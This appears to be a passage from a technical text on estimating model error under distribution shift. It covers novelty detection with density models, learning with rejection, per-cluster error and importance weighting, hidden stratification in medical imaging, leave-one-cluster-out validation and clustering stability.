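A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so its estimate of the density $p(x)$ doesn't depend on which classes a network had to separate. Bishop proposed treating low density as novelty. This can fail badly for images. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks. The models gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than their own training images.

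One possible explanation is that the densest region of a distribution can contain very few inputs. In a 1,000-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ units away because there is so much more space at that distance. A density-based detector would rate an input exactly at the centre as the most familiar possible, although samples almost never fall near it. A detector could instead test whether an input is typical, but Li and colleagues point out that typicality has several definitions, which can give very different results.

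More accurate models wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the exact density depends on the coordinates that describe the inputs. If $y = g(x)$ is a reversible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$, so inputs near 0 are rare and inputs near 1 are common. Describing the same inputs by $y = x^2$ changes neither the inputs nor their probabilities, but the new density is $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere, so no input is more novel than any other.

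The ratio $p(x|\text{novel})/p(x)$ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. Li and colleagues explain that a detector also needs this ratio to judge whether an input came from another distribution. But calculating it requires the density of the novel inputs, which can't be obtained from a model of familiar inputs.

They illustrate the difference with familiar inputs drawn from a bell curve centred at 0 and novel inputs from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. A density model with the correct centre has an AUROC of 0.855, since it also rates inputs far to the left of 0 as novel. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the familiar inputs very badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.921 because larger inputs now always get higher novelty scores. If the novel inputs had been centred at −2, the same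 badly fitted model would have had an AUROC of 0.079.

Li and colleagues found something similar with real images. They fitted a bell curve to a network's representations of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariances with a generic covariance. As they did so, the model described familiar images steadily worse but detected novel images steadily better.

### When detection is impossible to learn

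Fang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under two conditions, a learner that sees only familiar examples can't approach the best possible performance on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs at every proportion of novel inputs. The first condition is that the familiar and novel distributions overlap. The second is that the learner can choose from rules that include one with no error on familiar inputs and one with no error on novel inputs. The second condition is easy to meet when the only task is to flag novel inputs, because one rule can accept everything and another can flag everything.

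For the two bell curves centred at 0 and 2, the best rule flags inputs above about 3.3 if 1% of the inputs in use are novel. If 99% are novel, that rule is wrong for 89% of inputs, whereas flagging everything above −1.3 would be wrong for only 1%. The training data are the same in both situations, so a learner can't use them to determine which rule is better.

The proof does not rule out methods that have more information. A learner with some information about the inputs it is used on, even without their correct answers, may be able to distinguish the two situations.

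### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, an evaluator can score a detector by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers mostly treat this as a separate problem from detecting novel inputs. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines misclassification detection as finding wrong answers on familiar inputs, and selective classification as letting a model abstain when its confidence is too low.

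Low confidence makes more sense as a warning of error than of novelty. A blurred digit that could be a 4 or a 9 isn't novel, but the model is likely to misclassify it, so a detector should flag it. The ImageNet photographs with several objects, which counted against confidence-based detectors earlier, are a similar case.

Detectors that are good at identifying novel inputs aren't necessarily good at identifying failures, or vice versa. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised to detect novel inputs generally did worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating the whole system on familiar and novel inputs together, since most metrics measure only one kind of failure at a time.

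Joint evaluation would count the 70 correct answers in the earlier example as false alarms and the 45 errors on familiar inputs as misses. But the share of errors a detector catches is also measured on a particular set of test inputs, so, like a benchmark error estimate, it may not hold for other novel inputs.

### Learning with rejection

Theoretical work on rejection can do without that assumption. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, describe a learner that receives labelled inputs from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the distribution $Q$ it will meet in use. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. The correct answer to each input, $f(x)$, must be the same under both distributions, but $P$ and $Q$ can otherwise be completely different. The goal, called PQ learning, is to make the sum of two probabilities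 small:

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x \notin S] \;+\; \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq f(x) \text{ and } x\in S] \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first term is the share of familiar inputs that the learner rejects. Without it, a learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything. The second term is the share of inputs encountered in use that the learner accepts and gets wrong.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" inside some interval on a line and "no" outside it. The training inputs 4, 5 and 6 are "yes", while 2 and 9 are "no". The interval must start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A learner that rejects inputs in those two gaps can classify every other input without error. It accepts an input at 1,000, which is far from all the training data, and rejects an input at 3, which is close to two training inputs. A distance-based detector would reject 1,000 and accept 3.

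Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other sets of possible rules:

1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled inputs.
2. It looks for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs.
3. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs.
4. It stops when no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a chosen share of the unlabelled inputs.

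The correct rule $f$ is always one of the candidates, because it agrees with all the training labels. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted inputs, $f$ would disagree with it there, and the search would have found this disagreement. So the algorithm can limit its errors on the new inputs without using their correct labels.

The unlabelled inputs are essential. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that later receives scans of COVID-19 patients. Each scan may look normal, but a large cluster of similar new scans is suspicious, and a detector that examines one scan at a time can't detect the cluster. If the model is wrong about one accepted scan, many similar scans can raise the error without limit.

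They tested the idea on handwritten lower-case letters from EMNIST. When half of the new inputs were capitals, a simple version of their method had low error and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that uses no unlabelled inputs, also had low error but rejected 21% of ordinary letters. When half of the new inputs were instead near-copies of a few letters that the classifier had misclassified, SelectiveNet accepted them. The simple method could reject them because it used unlabelled inputs that showed how often they occurred.

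### What the guarantee bounds

Rejectron's guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, $d = 2$. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled inputs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$: the learner rejects at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of familiar inputs, and accepts and misclassifies at most $2\epsilon^*$ of inputs in use, where

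$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

For intervals, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 inputs of each kind, $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.045, so the second share is at most 9%. With 1,000 of each kind, the bound rises to 79%, which is useless. For the large neural networks in common use, $d$ is so large that the formula gives no useful bound at realistic sample sizes.

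The 9% is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. If the learner rejected 90% of the inputs in use, nearly all the accepted answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. There is also no fixed limit on the share of inputs it rejects in use, which can exceed the share of familiar inputs it rejects by up to the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. That distance is 1 if they don't overlap. A more useful bound is that rejected inputs that are at most $\Lambda$ times as common in use as in training make up at most $\Lambda\epsilon^*$ of all inputs in use.

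Guarantees are weaker when no available rule is perfect. If the best available rule is wrong on 1% of inputs under both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both shares are below about 3.5%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole set of inputs

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) proposes a learner that accepts or rejects the new distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the new inputs. This is closer to an ordinary error estimate because the error is measured over all the new inputs. The learner must accept when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, but it may reject a harmless shift, such as a speck in the corner of every image.

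Their main method compares moments, which are averages of the variables and of their products. The learner rejects the new inputs if their moments differ too much from those of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer.

Moment matching works for rules that lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the gap is also small on the new inputs, and the correct rule still lies between the two polynomials. Klivans and colleagues use this argument for simple models such as decision trees and half-spaces, which divide inputs with a flat boundary. The training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but the new inputs can follow any distribution.

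Efficient algorithms seem to need some condition on the training inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that without such a condition, rejecting whole distributions is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs. Both are believed to be intractable even for half-spaces. They become tractable for half-spaces if the learner can request correct answers for inputs of its choice before it sees the new inputs.

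Recent algorithms cover more models. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend efficient rejection of single inputs to richer logical formulas and to combinations of a few half-spaces. Their error bound also shows the cost of noisy labels. If $\eta$ is the permitted share of rejected training inputs, the bound is

$$\lambda_{test} + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\lambda_{train} + \min_{f}\text{err}_{train}(f)\right) + \epsilon$$

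Here $\lambda_{train}$ and $\lambda_{test}$ are the errors of the rule that does best on both distributions combined, and the minimum is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If $\lambda_{train}$ and the minimum are both 1% and the learner may reject 5% of training inputs, the middle term alone is 40%. The learner can't measure $\lambda_{test}$ from unlabelled inputs, so it can't tell how much the bound rises if the correct answers have changed.

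*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient accept-or-reject guarantees for neural networks. They cover networks that have a fixed number of layers, predict numbers, and use activation functions that can't change arbitrarily fast. The training inputs must either be bounded and satisfy a further technical condition, or have sufficiently rare extreme values. The algorithm fits a polynomial-based predictor that competes with the best network of this type. The guarantee applies only to that predictor, so the method can't certify a network that someone has already trained.

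## Classes made of clusters and errors measured per cluster

An input that passes a novelty check is close to inputs the evaluator has tested, but its correct answer may still differ from theirs. The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster have the same correct answer, or label. It comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. Matthias Seeger puts it informally by saying that two inputs should have the same label if they are connected by a path that runs only through regions where inputs are relatively common.

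Suppose people write sevens with crossbars of every length from short to long. A chain of common shapes then links any two crossed sevens, so they should have the same label. If hardly anyone writes a seven with only a trace of a bar, crossed and uncrossed sevens form separate clusters. The assumption allows a class to have several clusters, provided each cluster contains only one class.

### The exact assumption

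Seeger's wording leaves open what "relatively common" means. It also leaves open what it means for labels to match when the labels themselves are uncertain, as with a digit that half of its readers take for a 4 and half for a 9. Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, closed both gaps in 2006. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the label of $x$ is 1. Choose a density level $\lambda$ and collect all inputs at or above it:

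$$\Gamma(\lambda) = \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}$$

The clusters are the connected pieces of $\Gamma(\lambda)$. The assumption is that within each cluster, $\eta(x)$ is either at least 1/2 everywhere or below 1/2 everywhere. The more likely label is therefore the same throughout a cluster, though individual labels can differ from it.

For example, suppose 4s and 9s are equally common and differ in one measured feature, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 for 4s and at 2 for 9s. The density is about 0.20 at each centre and 0.054 halfway between them. With $\lambda = 0.1$ there are two clusters, and the assumption holds. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the density stays above $\lambda$ between the centres, so both digits fall in a single cluster and the assumption fails. Lowering $\lambda$ covers more inputs but makes the assumption harder to satisfy, and Rigollet leaves the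 choice of $\lambda$ to the user.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, about 23% of the inputs in this example lie outside both clusters. The assumption doesn't cover them, and Rigollet shows that unlabelled data don't speed up learning there.

Inside the clusters the assumption is powerful. Take a learner that knows the clusters and labels each one by a majority vote among $n$ labelled inputs. Its error inside the clusters exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

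$$2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

$\delta$ is the smallest product, over all clusters, of a cluster's share of the inputs and the average margin between the probabilities of its two labels. If two clusters each hold half the inputs and the more likely label in each has probability 0.9, the margin is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.4. A hundred labels then bring the excess error below 0.1 percentage points. Without such an assumption, the excess typically shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, Mey and Loog (2020) take the faster decrease as a sign of how strong the assumption is.

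Whether clusters are likely to follow the labels depends partly on how the data arise. Mey and Loog describe an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that if the inputs cause the labels, the distribution of the inputs carries no information about how the labels depend on them. For example, climate affects soil, so a cluster of places with similar climates may only reflect where the land happens to be, and soil properties needn't change at the cluster's edge. In handwriting, the digit a writer intends (the label) determines the shape on the page (the input), so it is more reasonable to expect clusters of shapes to follow the labels.

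An assumption that held in the test can also fail in use. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the network's representation placed the dog photographs among the cats, so a rule that labels whole clusters would label them as cats.

### From correct labels to errors

The cluster assumption concerns only the correct labels of inputs. Suppose every input in cluster A of the hypothetical benchmark is a 3. A new input in A should then also be a 3, but the model may not recognise it. If the model gave the same answer throughout A, its error there would be either 0 or 100%. The measured error of 2% means that the model gives different answers within the cluster.

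Inferring the error from the label therefore requires an extra premise. For a single input, the premise is that the model's error is uniform across the cluster, which is the fifth premise of the argument from resemblance. To forecast the average error over many new inputs in A, it is enough that they are distributed over the cluster in the same way as the tested ones, as with the area of applicability.

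### The mixture formula

Suppose every input in use belongs to exactly one cluster. Let $q_k$ be the share of inputs in cluster $k$, and $e_k$ the error that the evaluator measured there. The probability of a wrong answer in use splits into one term per cluster:

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_k Q(\text{cluster } k)\; Q(\text{wrong} \mid \text{cluster } k) = \sum_k q_k\, e_k$$

The first equality is a rule of probability and always holds. The second requires the error within each cluster to be the same in use as in the test, but the proportions of the clusters can change by any amount.

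Suppose that the model from the hypothetical benchmark is used where D supplies 40% of the inputs and each other cluster 20%.

| Cluster | Error | Share of tests | Contribution to test error | Share in use | Contribution to error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| B | 4% | 30% | 1.2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| D | 40% | 5% | 2.0% | 40% | 16.0% |
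| All | | 100% | 5.7% | 100% | 19.2% |

The error more than triples even though the model's error within each cluster is unchanged. The total variation bound would have been much less informative. The two sets of shares are 0.4 apart, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below 45.7%.

To use the formula, the evaluator needs the new shares, which they can estimate by assigning a sample of unlabelled inputs to the clusters and counting them. Even if the shares are unknown, the error on any mix of these four clusters must lie between the best cluster's 2% and the worst cluster's 40%.

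If some inputs come from a cluster that nobody tested, the overall error can only be bounded. Suppose a fifth cluster takes 10% of the inputs in use and the rest keep the mix in the table. The known clusters then contribute 0.9 × 19.2% = 17.3%. The new cluster contributes between 0 and 10 points, so the error lies between 17.3% and 27.3%. More tests in A, B, C and D can't narrow that range.

### Reweighting the test inputs

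The same 19.2% comes from weighting individual tests. Cluster D has 40% of the inputs in use and 5% of the tests, so each test in D counts 8 times, while a test in A counts only 0.4 times. The weighted number of mistakes is

$$10 \times 0.4 + 12 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 15 \times \tfrac{4}{3} + 20 \times 8 = 192$$

out of 1,000. The large weights make the result fragile, since a single extra mistake in D would add 0.8 percentage points.

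Statisticians call this importance weighting. It doesn't need clusters. With $p(x)$ as the density of test inputs and $q(x)$ as the density in use, each test can have its own weight:

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right]$$

This holds if every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in the test, and if the correct answers haven't changed. But the ratio is difficult to estimate for inputs as complicated as images, and a few test inputs with huge weights can dominate the result.

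The estimate fails completely when the distributions don't overlap. For the scanner that leaves a speck on every image, $q(x)$ is 0 for every tested input, so the estimated error is 0 however bad the model is. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) constructs a similar case to motivate its method, which lets the evaluator decide which differences to take into account.

With Mandoline, the evaluator writes slicing functions, which are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a film review contains the word "not". Mandoline replaces each input with its answers and compares how often the answers occur in the labelled test set and in an unlabelled sample from use. It then weights the test inputs to correct for the difference. The evaluator leaves out any question about specks because it would ruin the estimate.

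Ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and many of these would have few tests or none. Mandoline therefore doesn't calculate a separate weight for each combination. It fits one formula,

$$w(g) \propto e^{\delta \cdot \phi(g)}$$

where $\phi(g)$ lists the answers, together with products of answers for pairs of questions that the evaluator considers related, and $\delta$ holds the fitted coefficients. The evaluator can also enter how reliable each question is, and the fit allows for that.

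For the estimate to approach the true error as data accumulate, Chen and colleagues have to assume that

- the correct answer to a given input is as likely as before;
- every combination of the relevant properties that occurs in use can also occur in the test;
- the questions capture every change that matters for the labels or the model's errors;
- any change that they leave out has no bearing on either.

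If the questions miss a relevant property, the estimate is biased. Among inputs with the same answers, that property may be distributed differently in the test than in use, and the bias can be as large as that difference. Nobody can measure this difference for a property they haven't thought of.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on several shifts and recorded how far each estimate of accuracy was from the truth, on average.

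| Shift | No adjustment | Best ordinary weighting | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces go from 1% to 30% | 1.74 points | 0.53 points | 0.16 points |
| Online comments mention different identity groups | 1.62 points | 0.03 points | 0.12 points |
| Sentence pairs from SNLI to the more varied MNLI | 6.2 points | 5.5 points | 3.6 points |

On the face images, the model's accuracy was 97.5% for sharp images and 91% for blurred ones. For a set with 30% blurred images, the mixture formula gives 0.7 × 97.5% + 0.3 × 91% = 95.6%, which matches the measured accuracy. But the researchers had created this shift by changing the proportion of blurred images, and then had Mandoline group the images by blur. On the comments, where the identity groups were also known, ordinary weighting did slightly better than Mandoline.

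The harder tests are more informative. HANS is a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. In half of these pairs, the first sentence doesn't imply the second, compared with only 1.7% of the SNLI pairs with the same word overlap. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the SNLI test set so that there were examples to reweight, then estimated accuracy on the other 99%.

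With a single question about shared words, the estimate was wrong by 16.9 points. Successively adding questions about negation, sentence structure and the model's confidence reduced the error to 11.8, 6.9 and 5.9 points. A final question based on an ordinary importance-weighting classifier reduced it to 0.6. An evaluator without the correct answers for HANS would have had five different estimates and no direct way to tell which was closest.

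### Groups that the labels leave out

Evaluators often don't know which groups to check. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied classes that contain several kinds of case that the labels don't distinguish, which they call hidden stratification (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A model can do badly on one of these subclasses and still score well on the class as a whole.

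Their most worrying example is a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest x-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so doctors had already diagnosed the patients who had one. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

The model's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs on x-rays was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases already treated with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. A hospital that wanted to find collapsed lungs before treatment would care about the 0.77, since untreated cases can be fatal.

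The second example, a model for detecting hip fractures, had a much better overall result, with an AUROC of 0.994 and 98.1% of 643 fractures found. But it found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. Cervical fractures made up an eighth of the cases but about 7 of the 12 fractures that the model missed.

Wrong labels may partly explain some gaps between clusters. In a collection of limb x-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the degenerative cases had been labelled abnormal, so the lower figure may partly reflect label errors in both training and testing.

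A radiologist had to find or define all these subclasses, which takes a lot of work. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find them automatically. Within each class, they applied k-means, an algorithm that divides inputs into $k$ groups, each around a centre, to the model's representations of the test images. For each $k$ from 2 to 5, they picked the two sizeable clusters whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

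For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the clusters could well have noticed the difference. The method failed on the limb x-rays, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

### Finding bad clusters in the representation

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect subclasses with high error to be visible in a model's representation. The model's answer depends only on the representation. If two subclasses of the same class had identically distributed representations, the model would give them the same mix of answers, and because they share a correct label, their error rates would be equal. So if their error rates differ, the distributions of their representations must differ too.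 By the argument behind the total variation bound, an error gap of 50 percentage points means that the two distributions are at least 0.5 apart in total variation distance.

The argument guarantees some separation but not two tidy clusters. George, the method that Sohoni and colleagues built on it, works as follows:

1. It trains a model in the usual way.
2. It compresses the representations to fewer dimensions and clusters each class separately. Because standard clustering often missed small groups, it deliberately looks for too many clusters and then discards those that seem spurious.
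3. It measures the accuracy in each cluster and takes the lowest value as an estimate for the worst subclass.
4. It trains a new model to reduce the loss in the worst cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues tested it on image collections for which they knew the true subclasses. In one, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water, and the difficult images are the exceptions. Another is a collection of digits with most of the 8s removed, and the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5. The third is a collection of face photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary model from the first step.

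| Images | Overall | Worst cluster found | Worst true subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Faces | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |

The error on blond men was about 60%, although the overall error on the faces was only about 4%. The errors measured per cluster clearly showed a problem in all three cases, but understated it in two of them. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, yet blond men made up only about 14% of that cluster, and the easier images in it raised its accuracy.

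A representation from a separate model trained on a huge number of images gave a much purer cluster of blond men and an estimate of 33.9%, which was slightly too pessimistic. On the other datasets, George worked better with the original representation.

George also found a group that the researchers hadn't labelled. Nearly half the benign images in a collection of skin lesions contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, George split the remaining benign images, mostly separating lesions that had needed a biopsy from those that hadn't. The AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for images without a patch and 0.875 for the biopsy cases.

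Retraining on the worst cluster raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2% for birds and from 40.3% to 53.7% for faces, but lowered overall accuracy by one or two points. Sohoni and colleagues tested only image classification, and each of these hidden groups appeared in the data.

### Holding out whole clusters

For clusters without any tests, the mixture formula gives only a range. One way to narrow it is to treat a known cluster as if it were new. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) proposed leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation for models that search for new materials. Each fold is a cluster found by k-means. They repeated the procedure for every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and reported the median.

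Their reason was that materials scientists tend to make many small variations on a few successful compounds. Random folds then leave close relatives of the test compounds in the training data, as they do with field samples taken in tight groups. The cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors, all superconduct at unusually high temperatures, so one cuprate in the training data is enough for a good guess about the others. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (Morgan and Jacobs, 2020) calls this the twin problem.

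Meredig and colleagues compared a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values.

| Property | Random forest, random folds | Random forest, cluster held out | Nearest neighbour, random folds | Nearest neighbour, cluster held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Performance of thermoelectric materials | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
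| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

For steel, a nearly perfect correlation almost disappeared. With random folds, copying the nearest neighbour worked almost as well as the random forest, which suggests that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from having similar materials in the training data. When trained without cuprates, the model predicted that yttrium barium copper oxide, one of the best-known cuprates, was probably a below-average superconductor.

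Later work has found the same pattern. In *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022), a model that sorted materials into three temperature bands overfitted severely when it had to predict held-out clusters, and its accuracy depended much more on which cluster it was. Citrine Informatics' *Model Validation via (LOCO) CV* (2026) still warns users of random folds that they may overestimate performance. (The company sells software for materials development, and Meredig worked there.)

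Leave-one-cluster-out validation can usefully predict a model's error when the groups match the way people will use the model. Morgan and Jacobs studied 408 calculated values for how easily impurities move through 15 host metals. Cross-validation with three or five random folds gave a much lower error than the model had on a host absent from its training data. But leaving out one host at a time within the training data gave a good estimate of the error on the new host.

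This method treats the clusters as the sample. Suppose that holding out A, B, C and D in turn gave errors of 12%, 15%, 30% and 55%, an average of 28%. If the fifth cluster, with 10% of the inputs, had that average error, it would add about 2.8 points, for a total error of about 20.1% instead of a range from 17.3% to 27.3%. This estimate assumes that the fifth cluster differs from the others as much as they differ from each other, and it is based on very few observations, only four. The held-out errors also come from models trained on three clusters, while the model in use was trained on all four.

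### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

Sheridan (2013) compared ways of splitting data into training and test sets to estimate how accurately models would predict the activity of later chemical compounds. Random splits overestimated the models' accuracy, and leaving out whole classes of compounds underestimated it. Training on older compounds and testing on newer ones gave the closest estimate.

The mixture formula may explain why, since a chemistry project produces some compounds that resemble earlier ones and some that don't. A random split tests almost entirely the first kind, and a cluster split tests only the second. If the error were 10% on the first kind and 40% on the second, and 30% of the new compounds were of the second kind, the error in use would be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. A split by date roughly reproduces the right proportion without anyone defining clusters, as long as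 the project keeps choosing compounds in the same way.

*SIMPD* (2023) describes time splits as the accepted gold standard in medicinal chemistry, but notes that data with suitable dates are scarce outside large pharmaceutical companies. It offers an algorithm that splits public data to imitate the differences seen in real projects. Morgan and Jacobs recommend reporting at least both the error from random folds and the error from leaving out groups that reflect the planned use.

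A low error on a held-out cluster can also be misleading, because the cluster may closely resemble the training data. K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, whether or not there are gaps in the data. If it splits a dense region, inputs on one side of the split have close neighbours on the other, so the test measures interpolation rather than extrapolation.

Meredig and colleagues generated artificial data with three tight clusters and used k-means to divide it into different numbers of clusters. Across these settings, a random forest had a median correlation of 0.97 with clusters held out, almost the same as the 0.99 for random folds. The median hides a sharp drop in performance when k-means was set to find exactly three clusters, which was the most direct test of extrapolation. With more than three, k-means has to split a real cluster, so the model can learn from one part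 of it and predict the other.

Real data may not have clear clusters. Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022), in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*, divided a large database of inorganic crystals into five clusters and found no meaningful boundaries between them. They also note that uneven cluster sizes can make the test too hard. Sizes can differ by orders of magnitude, and if one cluster contains 90% of the materials, leaving it out mainly measures how a model performs when trained on the remaining tenth.

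Durdy and colleagues suggest transforming the data before clustering, which made cluster sizes more even on their data sets. They acknowledge that more even clusters don't necessarily make more chemical sense. Checking the clusters by hand is hardly practical, because repeating the clustering for each number of clusters from 2 to 10 produces 54 in total.

It is easier to check how far each held-out input is from the training data, as Meyer and Pebesma do when they set the threshold for their area of applicability. If the distances are about the same as with random folds, leaving out clusters has added little, and the resulting error shouldn't be used to predict the error on a truly new cluster.

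## Whether the clusters stay the same

An error rate for a cluster is only useful to someone who can find the same cluster again. In the hypothetical benchmark, the model got 15 of 150 tests wrong in cluster C (10%) and 20 of 50 in its neighbour D (40%). Suppose a colleague repeats the clustering and 30 of D's inputs, including 15 that the model got wrong, end up in C. C now has 30 errors in 180 tests (17%) and D has 5 in 20 (25%). The forecast for D has changed even though the model's answers and overall error rate are the same.

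An evaluator can avoid this by saving the cluster centres and assigning every later input to the nearest one. The mixture formula works for any fixed division of the inputs, provided the error inside each group stays the same. But a group with an arbitrary border may mix several kinds of input, and the group's error will change whenever the proportions of those kinds change. So it matters whether the clusters are real, and people often take a cluster's reappearance as a sign that it is. A cluster may fail to reappear in a new sample, in another network's representation, or at a later date.

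### With a new sample

A clustering algorithm is stable if it divides two samples from the same distribution in much the same way. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines instability as the expected distance between the two clusterings:

$$\text{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(C_K(S_n),\, C_K(S'_n)\right)\right]$$

Here $S_n$ and $S'_n$ are independent samples of $n$ inputs, and $K$ is the number of clusters. The distance $d$ can be the smallest share of inputs that the two clusterings label differently under any renaming of the clusters. For example, if one clustering labels six inputs 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and the other labels them 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, swapping the names in the second leaves one disagreement, so $d$ is 1/6. An evaluator with only one sample can cluster random parts of it, or copies with added noise. The noise has to be small enough to preserve the clusters but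 large enough that not every clustering looks stable.

A stable clustering can still be wrong. K-means looks for the $K$ centres that minimise the average squared distance from each input to its nearest centre. Suppose the inputs form three tight groups of equal size at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a line, and the evaluator asks for two clusters. Merging the groups at 0 and 4 gives an average squared distance of (4 + 4 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.7, while merging those at 4 and 10 gives (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. The first merge will have the lower average in any reasonably large sample, so an algorithm that always finds the minimum will merge the groups at 0 and 4 every time.

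If the model is wrong on 2% of inputs at 0 and 40% of inputs at 4, the merged cluster has a measured error of 21%. A user who gets nine inputs at 4 for every one at 0 will see an error of about 36% in that cluster, even though the cluster has reappeared exactly.

Symmetry can make a reasonable clustering unstable. If four equal groups of inputs lie at the corners of a square, splitting them into left and right halves is a reasonable choice of two clusters. Top and bottom halves fit equally well, so random variation in the sample determines which split is chosen. Two samples produce different splits half the time, and those splits disagree on half the inputs, so the instability is 1/4 however large the samples are.

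Von Luxburg gives the general result that, for large samples, an ideal k-means algorithm is stable if there is a single best solution and unstable if there are several. The number of best solutions usually depends on symmetries in the data, not on whether $K$ is right. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, the ideal algorithm would be stable for almost any $K$.

The actual algorithm can settle on a worse solution. It starts from some initial centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its inputs, and repeats. In the example on the line, starting with centres at 0 and 4 leads to centres at 0 and 7, because the group at 4 is closer to 7 than to 0. The other two pairs of starting groups lead to the better solution, so choosing among the three pairs at random would give the worse solution a third of the time, and the clustering would look unstable.

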